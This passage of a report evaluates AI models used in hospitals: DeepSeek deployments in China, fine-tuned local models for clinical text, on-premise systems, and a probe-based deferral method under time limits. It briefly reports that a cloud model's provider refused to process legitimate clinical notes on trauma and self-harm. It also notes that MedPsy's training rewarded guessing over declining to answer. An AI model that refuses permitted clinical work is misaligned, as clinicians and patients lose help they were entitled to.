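The hospital studies don't measure how many more false statements the smaller versions of R1 produce. Lv and colleagues describe the loss from distillation as slight and consider the small versions good enough for routine work, but they report no test comparing them with the full model. Jiang and colleagues recorded whether a hospital used R1, but not which size. A hospital that wanted this figure had to measure it itself, ideally by running both versions on the same few hundred records.

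### What the full model could do

Doctors tested the full R1 model on real records from ten Chinese hospitals in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). They removed the patients' identities, translated the records into English and entered them into DeepSeek's own online service in February and March 2025, when hospitals were installing the same model. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it.

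R1 gave a fully correct diagnosis from the admission notes in 30 of 47 cases (64%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%. Most of the partly correct answers from the seven models in the study left out a condition or named a more specific disease than the evidence supported. Entirely wrong diagnoses came from faulty reasoning about correctly read notes, never from invented details.

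R1 did better when the answer was in the text, correctly extracting information such as the reason for admission 97.7% of the time. It correctly answered 85% of the questions that called for a clinical inference and completed 83.5% of the summarising tasks correctly, such as listing the follow-up a patient needed. It therefore got about one in six summarising tasks wrong, which is a high error rate when a busy doctor may not check the summary against the record.

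One of OpenAI's reasoning models, used through Microsoft's cloud, also diagnosed 30 of the 47 cases correctly. A hospital that could afford to run the full R1 in early 2025 therefore lost little or no accuracy on this test by keeping its data on site. Any further loss from using a distilled version would be due to the hardware budget.

### What hospitals tested before they started

By late June 2025, Jiang and colleagues had found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of the top 100 hospitals. Hospitals intended 35 of them to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments or drugs, so most were meant for clinical use.

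For 21 of the 58 deployments (36%), hospitals disclosed that they had tested the system before using it. They published results for 13 (22%) and named risks and countermeasures for 5 (9%). None of the hospitals described the test cases or how they had calculated their scores.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may have run unpublished tests, but the dates suggest there was little time for thorough ones. Thirty-seven of the deployments went live within seven weeks of R1's release, and the first published study of DeepSeek in medicine appeared only on 28 February.

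The accuracy that hospitals announced was mostly higher than what researchers measured:

| Task | Hospitals' own figures | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, compared with a known answer | 90–100% | 62–89% |
| Diagnosis, judged by clinicians | not reported separately | 75.5–92.5% |
| Treatment and medication | 85–95% | 64–87% |

The hospitals and the researchers used different cases, so the gap doesn't prove that the hospitals exaggerated. A hospital may have tested one narrow task, such as spotting a single heart disease, on its own tidy records. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases, and none examined a system that a hospital had installed. Still, a hospital that found an accuracy of 65% would have had little reason to announce it.

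In the spring of 2025, researchers including Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, published a warning about DeepSeek in the medical journal JAMA. Shen reports that they said the model's tendency to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could create "substantial clinical risk". They expected some doctors to trust the model too much, and more careful doctors to have to check its answers with little time to do so.

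Their warning was about DeepSeek's models in general, but it applies at least as strongly to the distilled versions, which can store fewer medical facts. The Wire China, a news magazine, quotes Wong as saying that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate and monitor such a model in a hospital.

### Reported benefits and the doctor's check

Hospitals report large time savings. At Shanghai Fourth People's Hospital, doctors enter key facts and the system completes 80% of the record, according to Chen and Zhang. The Wire China reports that a hospital in Xuzhou cut the time for a round of follow-up calls from seven hours to ten minutes. This 42-fold improvement may be the source of the 40-fold gain that *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) claims. A community health centre described in *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* also intercepted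 136 inappropriate prescriptions during its trial.

Youxian People's Hospital in Sichuan reported that the system saved 15 to 20 minutes per patient and let doctors see about 30% more patients a day. The two figures are consistent only if a visit used to take more than an hour, or if doctors spent most of the saved time on something else. The community health centre reported that its system identified 39 categories of critical and emergency conditions with 98.6% accuracy. But none of these hospitals and clinics gave an error rate for the written records, so readers can't tell whether the faster paperwork was accurate.

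The main protection against errors is a rule that a doctor must check the output. Chen and Zhang note that Shanghai's plan for medical AI requires physicians to verify a diagnostic recommendation before they use it. Wang and Zhou report that Chinese rules require a qualified doctor to make the final diagnosis, and that rules on online medical care ban prescriptions generated automatically by AI. In March 2025, a group of legal and medical experts issued non-binding recommendations that hospitals assess their clinical needs, their data and infrastructure, and the legal and ethical risks before installing DeepSeek.

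A doctor's check works best for tasks grounded in the patient's information, such as summarising a visit. A doctor who has just examined the patient will probably notice an invented allergy in the summary. But when the model suggests a diagnosis the doctor hasn't considered, or a dose the doctor doesn't remember, checking takes research and time.

Clinicians are also likely to be least able to catch the model's errors where the model is weakest. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in The Lancet in which as few as one in five village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a common heart condition. Clinics with such staff are also the kind that can afford only a small model.

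The small model may still be better than nothing. The same article describes a study in which Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina 77% of the time, compared with 25% for physicians in a small city in Henan province. But Ernie Bot also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed inappropriate drugs at alarmingly high rates. Both sides could cite these results in the separate debate over whether poorer hospitals should have to meet the same standard as rich ones.

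Lv and colleagues expect distilled models to become the mainstream choice for ordinary hospitals, but they also call DeepSeek a risky choice for lower-level hospitals and suggest that waiting for more mature medical products may be wiser. For community health centres they recommend the cloud, which is cheap but requires sending patients' data off site.

### Developments in 2026

By 2026, leading hospitals were building their own systems. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that West China Hospital in Chengdu combines more than 10 general models with over 50 specialised ones. The hospital says its documentation system produced 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved 300,000 hours of paperwork, or about 16 minutes per record. Smaller institutions can take a similar approach at lower cost by using models fine-tuned for a single hospital task.

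Small clinics can also use a model that a large hospital has developed. Med-Go, built by doctors at Shanghai East Hospital, now runs in 46 community health centres in the city's Pudong district and in more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere. This spreads the cost of development and testing over many sites. China Daily gives no accuracy figures for Med-Go.

The strongest open-weight models have meanwhile become harder for hospitals to host. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, more than twice as much as R1 at 8 bits. A hospital that bought an eight-card server with 640 GB for DeepSeek in 2025 would need at least two more just to hold K3's weights.

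Official policy encourages adoption but leaves hospitals to pay much of the cost. According to The Wire China, guidelines from late 2025 call for AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030. In *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（下）*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang (2026) cites a supplier's estimate that a medical AI system often costs over a million yuan. China's public health insurance began covering some AI-assisted diagnosis in April 2026, but the same supplier notes that, under new guidance on laboratory tests, hospitals may not charge separately for AI. The deputy head of a county hospital in Shandong told Xinhua that good tools were available but the hospital struggled to adopt them widely because of the cost.

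Many medical staff in China don't use DeepSeek to write clinical documents, even where their hospitals have installed it. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 medical staff at 102 institutions. Of these, 43% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80% had never used it to write clinical documents. Reported deployment was 48% in eastern China and 23% in the poorer west. Liu and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and online platforms, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

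Limited use may be one reason documented harm is scarce. Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court cases in 2025 and found no liability dispute caused by medical AI software. A widely shared story about a family suing in Beijing for 3 million yuan over an AI misdiagnosis turned out to be invented.

The disputes that researchers have described began when patients consulted DeepSeek themselves. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* describes a 54-year-old man who asked DeepSeek about his case after an uncomplicated gallbladder operation. DeepSeek suggested non-surgical treatments, and the man then filed a complaint against his surgeons.

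The lack of court cases is a poor guide to how often hospital models are wrong. Doctors delete the false statements they spot, and if they miss one, they may never learn that the model caused the resulting mistake. Jiang and colleagues found only one hospital, Fudan University's children's hospital, that reported using an evaluation framework to monitor its system's clinical advice, and it published no details.

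## Fine-tuned local models for hospital text

A hospital that has to use a small local model may lose almost no accuracy if it trains the model for one narrow task. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, fine-tuned a model with 12 billion parameters to read reports of head scans and record how old any bleeding was. It labelled 85 of 100 test reports entirely correctly, compared with 66 before fine-tuning and 86 for GPT-4o, a cloud model that OpenAI released in 2024.

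### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input, such as a scan report, with the desired output. The software adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely, as in the original training but with far fewer examples.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each table of original weights W unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, A and B, whose product corrects it:

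new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The number r is how many columns B has and how many rows A has, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Mansuri and colleagues also stored the original weights at 4 bits. They estimate that training needed at most 20 GB of graphics memory, which a good consumer card has, and it took under two hours.

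LoRA adds too few weights to let a model store many more facts, but a grounded task such as copying facts out of a report doesn't require many. The model mainly has to know what the words mean, for example that "hyperdense" blood on a scan is usually fresh, and it can use that knowledge for every report. The head-scan model was also limited to answering yes or no for each of four categories of bleeding, which allows 16 possible outputs. It could choose the wrong output but couldn't invent a measurement or a drug.

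### Copying facts out of a report

Mansuri and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 2,000 real reports for training, after software had removed the patients' identities. They also tried a more private method, training a model on 2,000 imitation reports written by GPT-4o. That model got only 58 of the 100 test reports entirely right, fewer than the untrained model. The method that worked therefore required the hospital to send de-identified real reports to a cloud provider once. A hospital that isn't allowed to do that would have to pay people to label the reports or use a large local model to do it.

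The small model also inherited its teacher's weaknesses. Both models found all 40 reports of fresh bleeding but wrongly gave that label to about seven others. They did worst on old bleeding, which they confused with traces of past strokes and surgery. All the test reports came from one institution, and only six described old bleeding.

Cost is a poor reason to copy this set-up. Mansuri and colleagues calculate that a report costs $0.00016 locally and $0.0024 through GPT-4o, but they assume that the hospital keeps its $8,000 graphics card busy for 4,000 hours a year. A department with 1,000 reports a day would pay OpenAI about $880 a year, so it would need about nine years to recover the price of a card bought for this job alone. The better reasons to use a local model are that reports stay in the hospital and that the model changes only when the hospital changes it.

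Newer cloud models don't necessarily do better at this kind of work. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) gave 13 models 614 questions about radiology reports. Each model had to copy out the passage that answered the question or reply that the report didn't answer it. Scores range from 0 to 1 and mainly measure how many words the model's passage shares with the one that doctors marked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.748, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.714. Another team had already published a score of 0.775 for a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters.

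Sinha and McDonald did not rerun the small model. Its lead may partly reflect the doctors' style of marking passages, because the cloud models often found the right passage but started or stopped at a different word from the doctors. Fine-tuning teaches a model where the doctors draw those boundaries, which raises its score without making it more useful.

Fine-tuning can also make a model report things that aren't there. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* tested local models on finding 19 kinds of information in dental notes, such as drug allergies, smoking and the stage of gum disease. For each kind, the model drafted 20 versions of its own instructions, using 200 notes that dentists had annotated, and the software kept up to three of the best. The model used each of these to judge whether a sentence contained the information, and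 extracted it if most of the answers were yes.

The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 other notes, in which dentists had marked 6,013 items. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, gave these results. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Marked items found | Extracted items that were right | Wrong items, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only its own instructions | 76% | 80% | 1,160 |
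| Fine-tuning | 90% | 62% | 3,350 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 79% | 95% | 260 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly tripled the number of wrong items. One likely reason is that the training set had three sentences without the information for every sentence with it, while in real notes the ratio could be over 100 to one. A model trained this way may report finding the information too often.

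The second round of training, direct preference optimization, removed most of these errors. The researchers collected the fine-tuned model's mistakes, paired each with the correct answer, and trained the model to prefer the correct one. But the same procedure reduced the share of items that a 9-billion-parameter model from Google found from 64% to 1%.

Many of the wrong items were probably real words from the note, put in the wrong category. The models sometimes confused a drug allergy with a drug the patient was taking, or a relative's illness with the patient's own. Such a mistake can be as dangerous as an invented fact, and it is harder to spot because the words appear in the note. The researchers used notes from one institution and did not test a cloud model, so their results show that a local model can become accurate, but not how it compares with the best available models.

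A model can make checking easier by quoting its evidence. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes a local model with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that looks for 13 findings in chest reports. For each finding, it returns a label, a status (present, absent or uncertain) and the exact words from the report. Ordinary software can confirm that those words occur in the report, although a person still has to judge whether they support the label.

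### From copying to judging

Emergency departments need models that can draw conclusions nobody has written down yet. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, fine-tuned eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on records from an American hospital database. Each model read the patient's history and vital signs, then rated the urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, named up to three suitable specialties and suggested three diagnoses. The table compares the best local result on each measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cloud model from 2025.

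| Measure | Best fine-tuned local model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact urgency level | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Urgency, also accepting one level too urgent | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Specialties matched | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnoses matched | 68.8% | 74.4% |
| At least one diagnosis right | 74.0% | 84.1% |

The local models did well when choosing from a short list and worse on diagnosis, which has far more possible answers. One would expect this if small models mainly lack stored facts. Fine-tuning could help a great deal on the easier tasks. It raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on exact urgency from 29% to 65%, above Claude's.

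The comparison favours the local models, however. They had learned from about 1,250 cases how this hospital's nurses assign urgency levels, while Claude received only the instructions. The best local model, chosen from 24 combinations of model and training method, got the exact urgency level right for only about 14 more patients than Claude, out of some 420. The "correct" specialties came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, which derived them from the final diagnoses, so the local models had also learned Claude's way of labelling.

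Neither kind of model was safe to use unsupervised for the most urgent patients. Of the 33 patients at level 1, who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, one of the fine-tuned models identified eight and Claude identified none. A hospital that looked only at the overall percentages would have missed these failures.

*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) tests how much fine-tuning can help when the answer isn't in the text. The research arm of Tether, a cryptocurrency company, took general models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained them on answers from a medical model with 235 billion. On seven sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 27 billion parameters, averaged 70.0%.

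Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of what a model can recall without options to choose from, so these scores don't establish that a phone can now hold a large model's medical knowledge. The same limit applies to the phone models' high scores on science questions. On the hardest of the seven sets, MedPsy answered 31% of questions correctly and MedGemma 25%. Vitabile and colleagues' main comparisons include no frontier cloud model.

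The training may even have encouraged guessing. In the last stages of training, the model received 1 point for a correct answer with written reasoning and 0.1 for a wrong one with reasoning. Under this rule, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325 points on average, while declining to choose earns at most 0.1. Vitabile and colleagues did not report how often MedPsy declines to answer, but they warn that it can make confident but incorrect medical statements.

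The 4-billion-parameter MedPsy also did well on questions about supplied patient records of 5,000 to 7,000 words, scoring 86% and 88% on two tasks, against 83% and 80% for MedGemma. Quantised to 4 bits, it takes up 2.6 GB and scored less than one point lower on the tests. The smaller MedPsy lost 12 points at about 3 bits, and Vitabile and colleagues advise against using it for medicine below 4 bits.

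### Writing free text

Few researchers have measured how often a fine-tuned local model invents something when it writes whole sentences. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, did so with a 4-billion-parameter model that turns doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. They compared it with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI cloud model from 2025, on 250 artificial conversations. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked every statement in each note against the conversation and sent faulty notes back for revision, with up to three rounds per note.

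| | Fine-tuned local model | GPT-4.1 | Notes supplied with the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements the checker counted as unsupported | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Critical inventions in all notes | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| Notes the checker accepted | 75% | 98% | 32% |

The local model made twice as many unsupported statements as the other model and 13 times as many critical ones, although Fatehi and colleagues describe the two as nearly equal in factual accuracy (98.4% against 99.2%). Narrow training had closed the gap for the head-scan labels but did not do so here, probably because a note contains dozens of statements and the model is free to word each one.

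The checker caught all 13 critical inventions counted, but that total came from the checker itself, and no doctors searched the accepted notes for errors it had missed. It also flagged critical inventions in nine of the notes supplied as correct examples, so either those notes contain errors or the checker raises false alarms.

When Fatehi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the 62 rejected notes, the total accepted by the checker rose to 249 of the 250 notes. This combination saves money, but patients' data still leaves the building because the checker runs in the cloud and reads every conversation. One clear advantage of the local model was that it wrote acceptable notes for two conversations about trauma and self-harm that GPT-4.1's provider refused to process.

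University Hospital Bonn tried free text with real patients' data. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), Nowak, Laß and colleagues describe installing DeepSeek-R1, which many Chinese hospitals had adopted, on a server with eight graphics cards. They used a compressed copy of the full 671-billion-parameter model and did not fine-tune it. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run an even larger model, with about a trillion parameters, on its closed network since September 2026.

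The Bonn system is designed for the possibility that an attacker is already inside it. The chat software and the model run on an internal network with no route to the internet, a firewall blocks outgoing traffic, and the system shuts down its programs if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The hospital's data protection officer, information security officer, compliance department and works council all had to approve the system. They required, among other things, that it delete chats within 30 days, that staff take a course before using it, and that the hospital not monitor individual employees' use.

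For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists could use ten ready-made templates in their daily work. Afterwards they reported any critical errors, meaning invented, missing or incorrect statements that could have harmed a patient if nobody had corrected them.

| Task | Radiologists who used it | Reported a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a conclusion from the findings | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 2 |
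| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 |
| Putting a CT report into a standard layout | 5 | 1 |
| Six other tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients | 2 to 13 per task | 0 |

The template for conclusions included instructions to use only the report and not to speculate, but these evidently weren't enough. Nowak and colleagues conclude that transforming an existing text is safer than generating new content. The result for translation and simplification fits this, but correcting a report also starts from an existing text, and two of the 18 users of the correction template saw critical errors. Only two radiologists used the translation template, so the lack of critical errors there is weak evidence that it is safe.

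These figures count people rather than documents and include only errors that someone noticed. They can't give an error rate or show whether a cloud model would have done better. The radiologists found the system stable and easy to use. They were less impressed by its help with diagnosis codes, because checking a suggested code took about as long as looking one up. Bonn has since made the system available to its more than 10,000 employees.

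### Answers that clinicians wrote in advance

A hospital can prevent invented medical replies by not letting a model write them. Sato, Matsushita and colleagues (2025), in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, built such a system for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach). Specialists supervised a collection of questions and answers, with about 4,000 questions on tooth extraction and 1,600 on gastroscopy.

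A small model with 560 million parameters converts each stored question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a patient types a question, the model converts it the same way, and the software looks for the stored question with the most similar numbers. If the similarity is above about 0.9, the patient receives the stored answer word for word. Otherwise, the software treats the message as small talk, and an 8-billion-parameter model replies.

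Sato and colleagues tested this sorting on 400 messages, half of them medical, and the software made seven mistakes. GPT-4o made six and Google's Gemini none. Four of the seven were harmless, such as treating a question about holiday plans as medical. In the other three, the software took a medical question for small talk, including "What should I do if I feel numbness in my tongue or lips?" The system sends such questions to the only part of it that can invent an answer. Passing every unmatched question to a nurse would be safer, although the nurse would also receive some small talk.

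The test did not measure whether patients got the right stored answer. A patient who asks about stopping one blood thinner could receive correct advice about another, which would mislead them as badly as a made-up answer. Also, other language models drafted the test messages in neat standard Japanese, which real patients may not write.

The system can't answer a question that the specialists didn't foresee. It can't use a patient's own records, combine two answers for someone who is both pregnant and diabetic, or explain an answer in different words to a patient who didn't understand it. If the hospital changes its fasting rules, the system repeats the old ones until someone updates the collection. It suits a clinic that gets many similar questions, but it can't replace the Bonn system because it can't summarise a record or write a letter.

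### Questions outside the task

A fine-tuned model is least predictable when its input is unlike its training examples. Mansuri and colleagues trained their models only on reports that described bleeding, because in practice another step would filter out the rest, but they included 19 reports without bleeding in the test. The best model gave none of these a false label, although with so few reports its true error rate could be as high as 15%. Another version, trained on the same real reports but using a different output method, falsely reported bleeding in four. The worst version, trained on imitation reports, did so in eight.

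Cloud models also answer questions that the report doesn't answer. A quarter of Sinha and McDonald's questions were of this kind, and each of the 13 models answered between 12% and 26% of them anyway. Claude Opus 5 answered 16%, the same share as an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, which can run on a consumer graphics card. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model with the higher overall score does better or worse, because its developers published no separate figure for unanswerable questions.

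Showing the models an example of an unanswerable question helped only a little. Across all 13 models, false answers fell by a net 55, but the models also withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers had been at least half right. Sinha and McDonald had more success with a vote, counting a model's answer only if enough of the other models had also found one. This cut false answers by four percentage points without measurably lowering the overall score, but a hospital would have to run several models to use it.

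Hospitals can avoid much of the problem through software design. If a program accepts only head-scan reports and returns four labels, staff cannot ask it about a drug dose. In Bonn, the templates were starting points in a chat window, where a radiologist could also type any other question. A model's accuracy on its narrow task is very weak evidence of how well it will answer those other questions.

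## A medical question-answering model under a time limit

A time limit can make a local model less accurate even if its weights stay the same. Alkiek and colleagues gave a version of Qwen3.5 4B 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The model answered 78.8% correctly when it replied directly, which took 9.8 seconds on average. When it first wrote out a long chain of reasoning, it answered 86.2% correctly but took 81 seconds. A doctor who can wait only 30 seconds therefore gets about 50% more wrong answers (21.2% instead of 13.8%).

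### Where the seconds go

Nearly all of the delay comes from writing. On the data-centre graphics card that Alkiek and colleagues used, the model took 0.08 seconds to read a question and 0.01714 seconds to write each token. A direct answer averaged 565 tokens, because the model had to give brief reasons for its choice, and a reasoned one averaged 4,723:

direct: 0.08 + 565 × 0.01714 = 9.8 seconds

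reasoned: 0.08 + 4,723 × 0.01714 = 81.0 seconds

Asking the model for three direct answers and using the majority answer took 29.1 seconds and scored only 80.0%. A larger version, with 27 billion parameters, scored 88.4% in 29.9 seconds without long reasoning, so a hospital with a bigger server could avoid much of the loss. The 29.9-second figure is doubtful, however, because the model's weights take up 54 GB at the stated 16-bit precision and the card has 48 GB of memory.

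The same trade-off can occur with cloud models. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tested how well models read eye charts, xAI's Grok scored 64.1% in about 8 seconds with its thinking mode off and 96.6% in about 85 seconds with it on. OpenAI's GPT scored 97.0% without a thinking mode and slightly less with one.

A time limit may harm a stronger model less. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested two Anthropic cloud models on decisions about simulated laboratory samples. Reasoning reduced the average loss from bad decisions by 79% for Claude Haiku 5.5, the weaker of the two. The study detected no improvement for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without reasoning. If the same holds for local models, an organisation that has to use a small model also depends more on the reasoning that a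 time limit cuts short.

Vitabile and colleagues trained MedPsy, their medical model for phones and laptops, to reason more briefly by deducting points for answers longer than 2,048 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 909 tokens per answer, compared with 2,953 for the model they started from. When they cut off its reasoning at 300 tokens, its average score on seven medical tests fell only from 70.5% to 68.1%.

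### Estimating whether an answer is right

HARISSA, a system by Alkiek and colleagues, lets a model reason only about the questions that seem to need it. This requires estimating whether a quick answer is right.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The list can be thousands of numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from these numbers, in this case whether the model's answer is correct. It multiplies each number h by a learned weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability:

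z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The calculation adds no noticeable delay, because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

HARISSA uses two kinds of probe. The prefill probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and estimates whether a particular way of answering will succeed. The answer probe reads the hidden state at the end of a finished answer and estimates whether that answer is right.

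To train the probes, Alkiek and colleagues had the model answer 10,178 MedQA questions both directly and with reasoning, and graded the results. They used LoRA to fine-tune the model so that its hidden states showed more clearly which answers were correct, then fitted the probes. They used another 1,272 questions to adjust the probabilities to match how often the answers were right. The fine-tuning hardly changed the answers. The original model scored 78.6% when answering directly and 84.8% with reasoning.

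A common measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On MedQA, the answer probe reached 0.83 but the prefill probe only 0.63. A classifier given only the question text reached 0.54. The model's state before it answers therefore contains some information about whether it will succeed, but much less than its state afterwards.

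### Skip, continue, deliver or defer

With a single model, HARISSA works through these steps:

1. The model reads the question. If the prefill probe's estimate for a direct answer is below a "skip" threshold, the system goes straight to step 3.
2. The model writes a direct answer. If the answer probe's estimate is high enough, the system delivers the answer and stops. Otherwise it discards the answer.
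3. The model reasons at length and writes a new answer.
4. The system delivers the new answer if the answer probe's estimate is high enough. Otherwise it defers, which means that it withholds the answer and passes the question to a person.

Alkiek and colleagues chose the thresholds on the 1,272 questions they had set aside. The best skip threshold for the single model was zero, so it never skipped the direct answer. The prefill probe was too inaccurate to make skipping worthwhile.

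On MedQA, with deferral switched off, the system accepted 71.4% of the direct answers and reasoned about the other 28.6% of questions. The average time per question was therefore 9.8 + 0.286 × 81.0 = 33.0 seconds. Its accuracy was 85.7%, half a percentage point lower than when it reasoned about every question.

This average combines a wait of about 10 seconds for most users with one of about 91 seconds for the rest, who wait longer than if the model had reasoned from the start. HARISSA saves time over a working day, but it can't guarantee an answer within 30 seconds. Under such a limit, when the probe rejected a direct answer, HARISSA would have to deliver it anyway or pass the question to a person immediately.

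Skipping was more useful on a server with four sizes of the model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, all answering without long reasoning. HARISSA skipped the smallest model on most MedQA questions and scored 81.8% in 11.6 seconds. Two earlier systems, FrugalGPT and Self-REF, scored 69.4% and 69.7% in 11.4 seconds because they always tried the smallest model first. The 4-billion-parameter model alone scored 78.8% in 9.8 seconds, so a hospital could get most of HARISSA's 12-point lead by choosing that size and using no probes.

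The time saved also depends on the model. For a small Gemma 4 model, reasoning took only 1.5 times as long as a direct answer on MedQA, so skipping it could save little time. For Cogito, an 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning improved accuracy so much that HARISSA used it on every MedQA question.

### The price of a second

Alkiek and colleagues judge a system by a single number, R, where lower is better:

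R = share of wrong answers + λ × average seconds + μ × share of questions deferred

The cost of one second of waiting is λ, and the cost of one deferral is μ, both measured in wrong answers. If λ is 0.001, 1,000 seconds of waiting count as much as one wrong answer. If λ is 0.01, 100 seconds do. These are the results for MedQA without deferral:

| Method | Share wrong | Seconds | R if λ = 0.001 | R if λ = 0.01 |
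|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.212 | 9.8 | 0.222 | 0.310 |
| Reasoning on every question | 0.138 | 81.0 | 0.219 | 0.948 |
| HARISSA | 0.143 | 33.0 | 0.176 | 0.473 |

HARISSA does best under the lower penalty for delay. Under the higher penalty, direct answering does best, although it is the least accurate of the three methods. The calculation keeps HARISSA's thresholds fixed. If its operators reset them for the higher penalty, HARISSA would reason less often and behave more like direct answering, so time pressure would still reduce accuracy.

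The choice between HARISSA and direct answers changes at a λ of about 0.003. HARISSA adds 23.2 seconds and prevents 0.069 wrong answers per question, or one wrong answer for every 336 seconds of extra waiting. Waiting five and a half minutes seems worthwhile to avoid a wrong drug dose, but a hospital might not accept that delay for a trivial question. The formula counts every wrong answer equally, so an organisation would need different values of λ for different kinds of question.

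### Hard deadlines, busy servers and phones

A penalty per second of delay also doesn't describe a hard deadline, after which an answer is worthless. In one experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, Haiku had to accept or reject a laboratory sample, and the laboratory automatically rejected it if no answer arrived within 2.1 seconds. Accepting a good sample earned about 1 point and accepting a bad one lost about 1. When Haiku reasoned before answering, the answers that arrived on time scored 0.05 points more on average than automatic rejection, while the late ones would have scored 0.25 more if they had counted.

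The answers that missed the deadline were therefore worth more than those that met it. Suppose half of the reasoned answers arrive on time, and these are worth 0.05 points on average, while the late ones are worth 0.35. The gain is then 0.025 points per question. Multiplying the average value of all reasoned answers, 0.2, by the half that arrive on time gives 0.1, which is four times the actual gain. A clinic could make the same mistake by multiplying a model's accuracy in an untimed test by the share of answers that arrive on time.

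More answers arrive late when requests share a machine. Barazandeh and colleagues sent simultaneous requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one graphics card, with a deadline of 45 seconds. With 8 requests, 79.2% of the reasoned answers arrived on time, but with 56, only 1.4% did. At the higher load, the card produced three times as much text per second in total, but each answer took longer. Alkiek and colleagues timed one question at a time, so a hospital where many doctors share a server can't rely on their figures for its busiest hour.

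Phones are slower still. Vitabile and colleagues measured 6.6 tokens per second for their 4-billion-parameter model on a OnePlus 13. At that speed, a 565-token direct answer takes about 85 seconds and a 4,723-token answer takes about 12 minutes. Even the direct answer takes longer than the reasoned answer took on the data-centre card. MedPsy's shorter answers still took 105 seconds on the phone, in a test of only three questions. Heat can slow phones further. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), continuous use reduced a Galaxy S24 Ultra's speed by 15% and an iPhone's by 41.5%.

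A good laptop doesn't have this problem. The 4-bit MedPsy generated 84 tokens per second on one with Apple's M5 Pro processor, compared with the 58 that Alkiek and colleagues got from an uncompressed model on their card.

### Leaving a question to a person

With deferral switched on, the single-model system withheld 8.7% of its MedQA answers. Wrong answers fell from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%. The other two tests were MedMCQA, which contains questions from medical entrance exams, and BBH, a set of general reasoning problems:

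| Test | Questions deferred | Wrong answers without deferral | Wrong answers with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5% | 17.4% |
| BBH | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

Of every 8.7 MedQA answers withheld, 4.6 were wrong, or about 53%. By the formula for R, deferral was therefore worthwhile if passing a question to a person is less than about 0.53 times as bad as giving a wrong answer.

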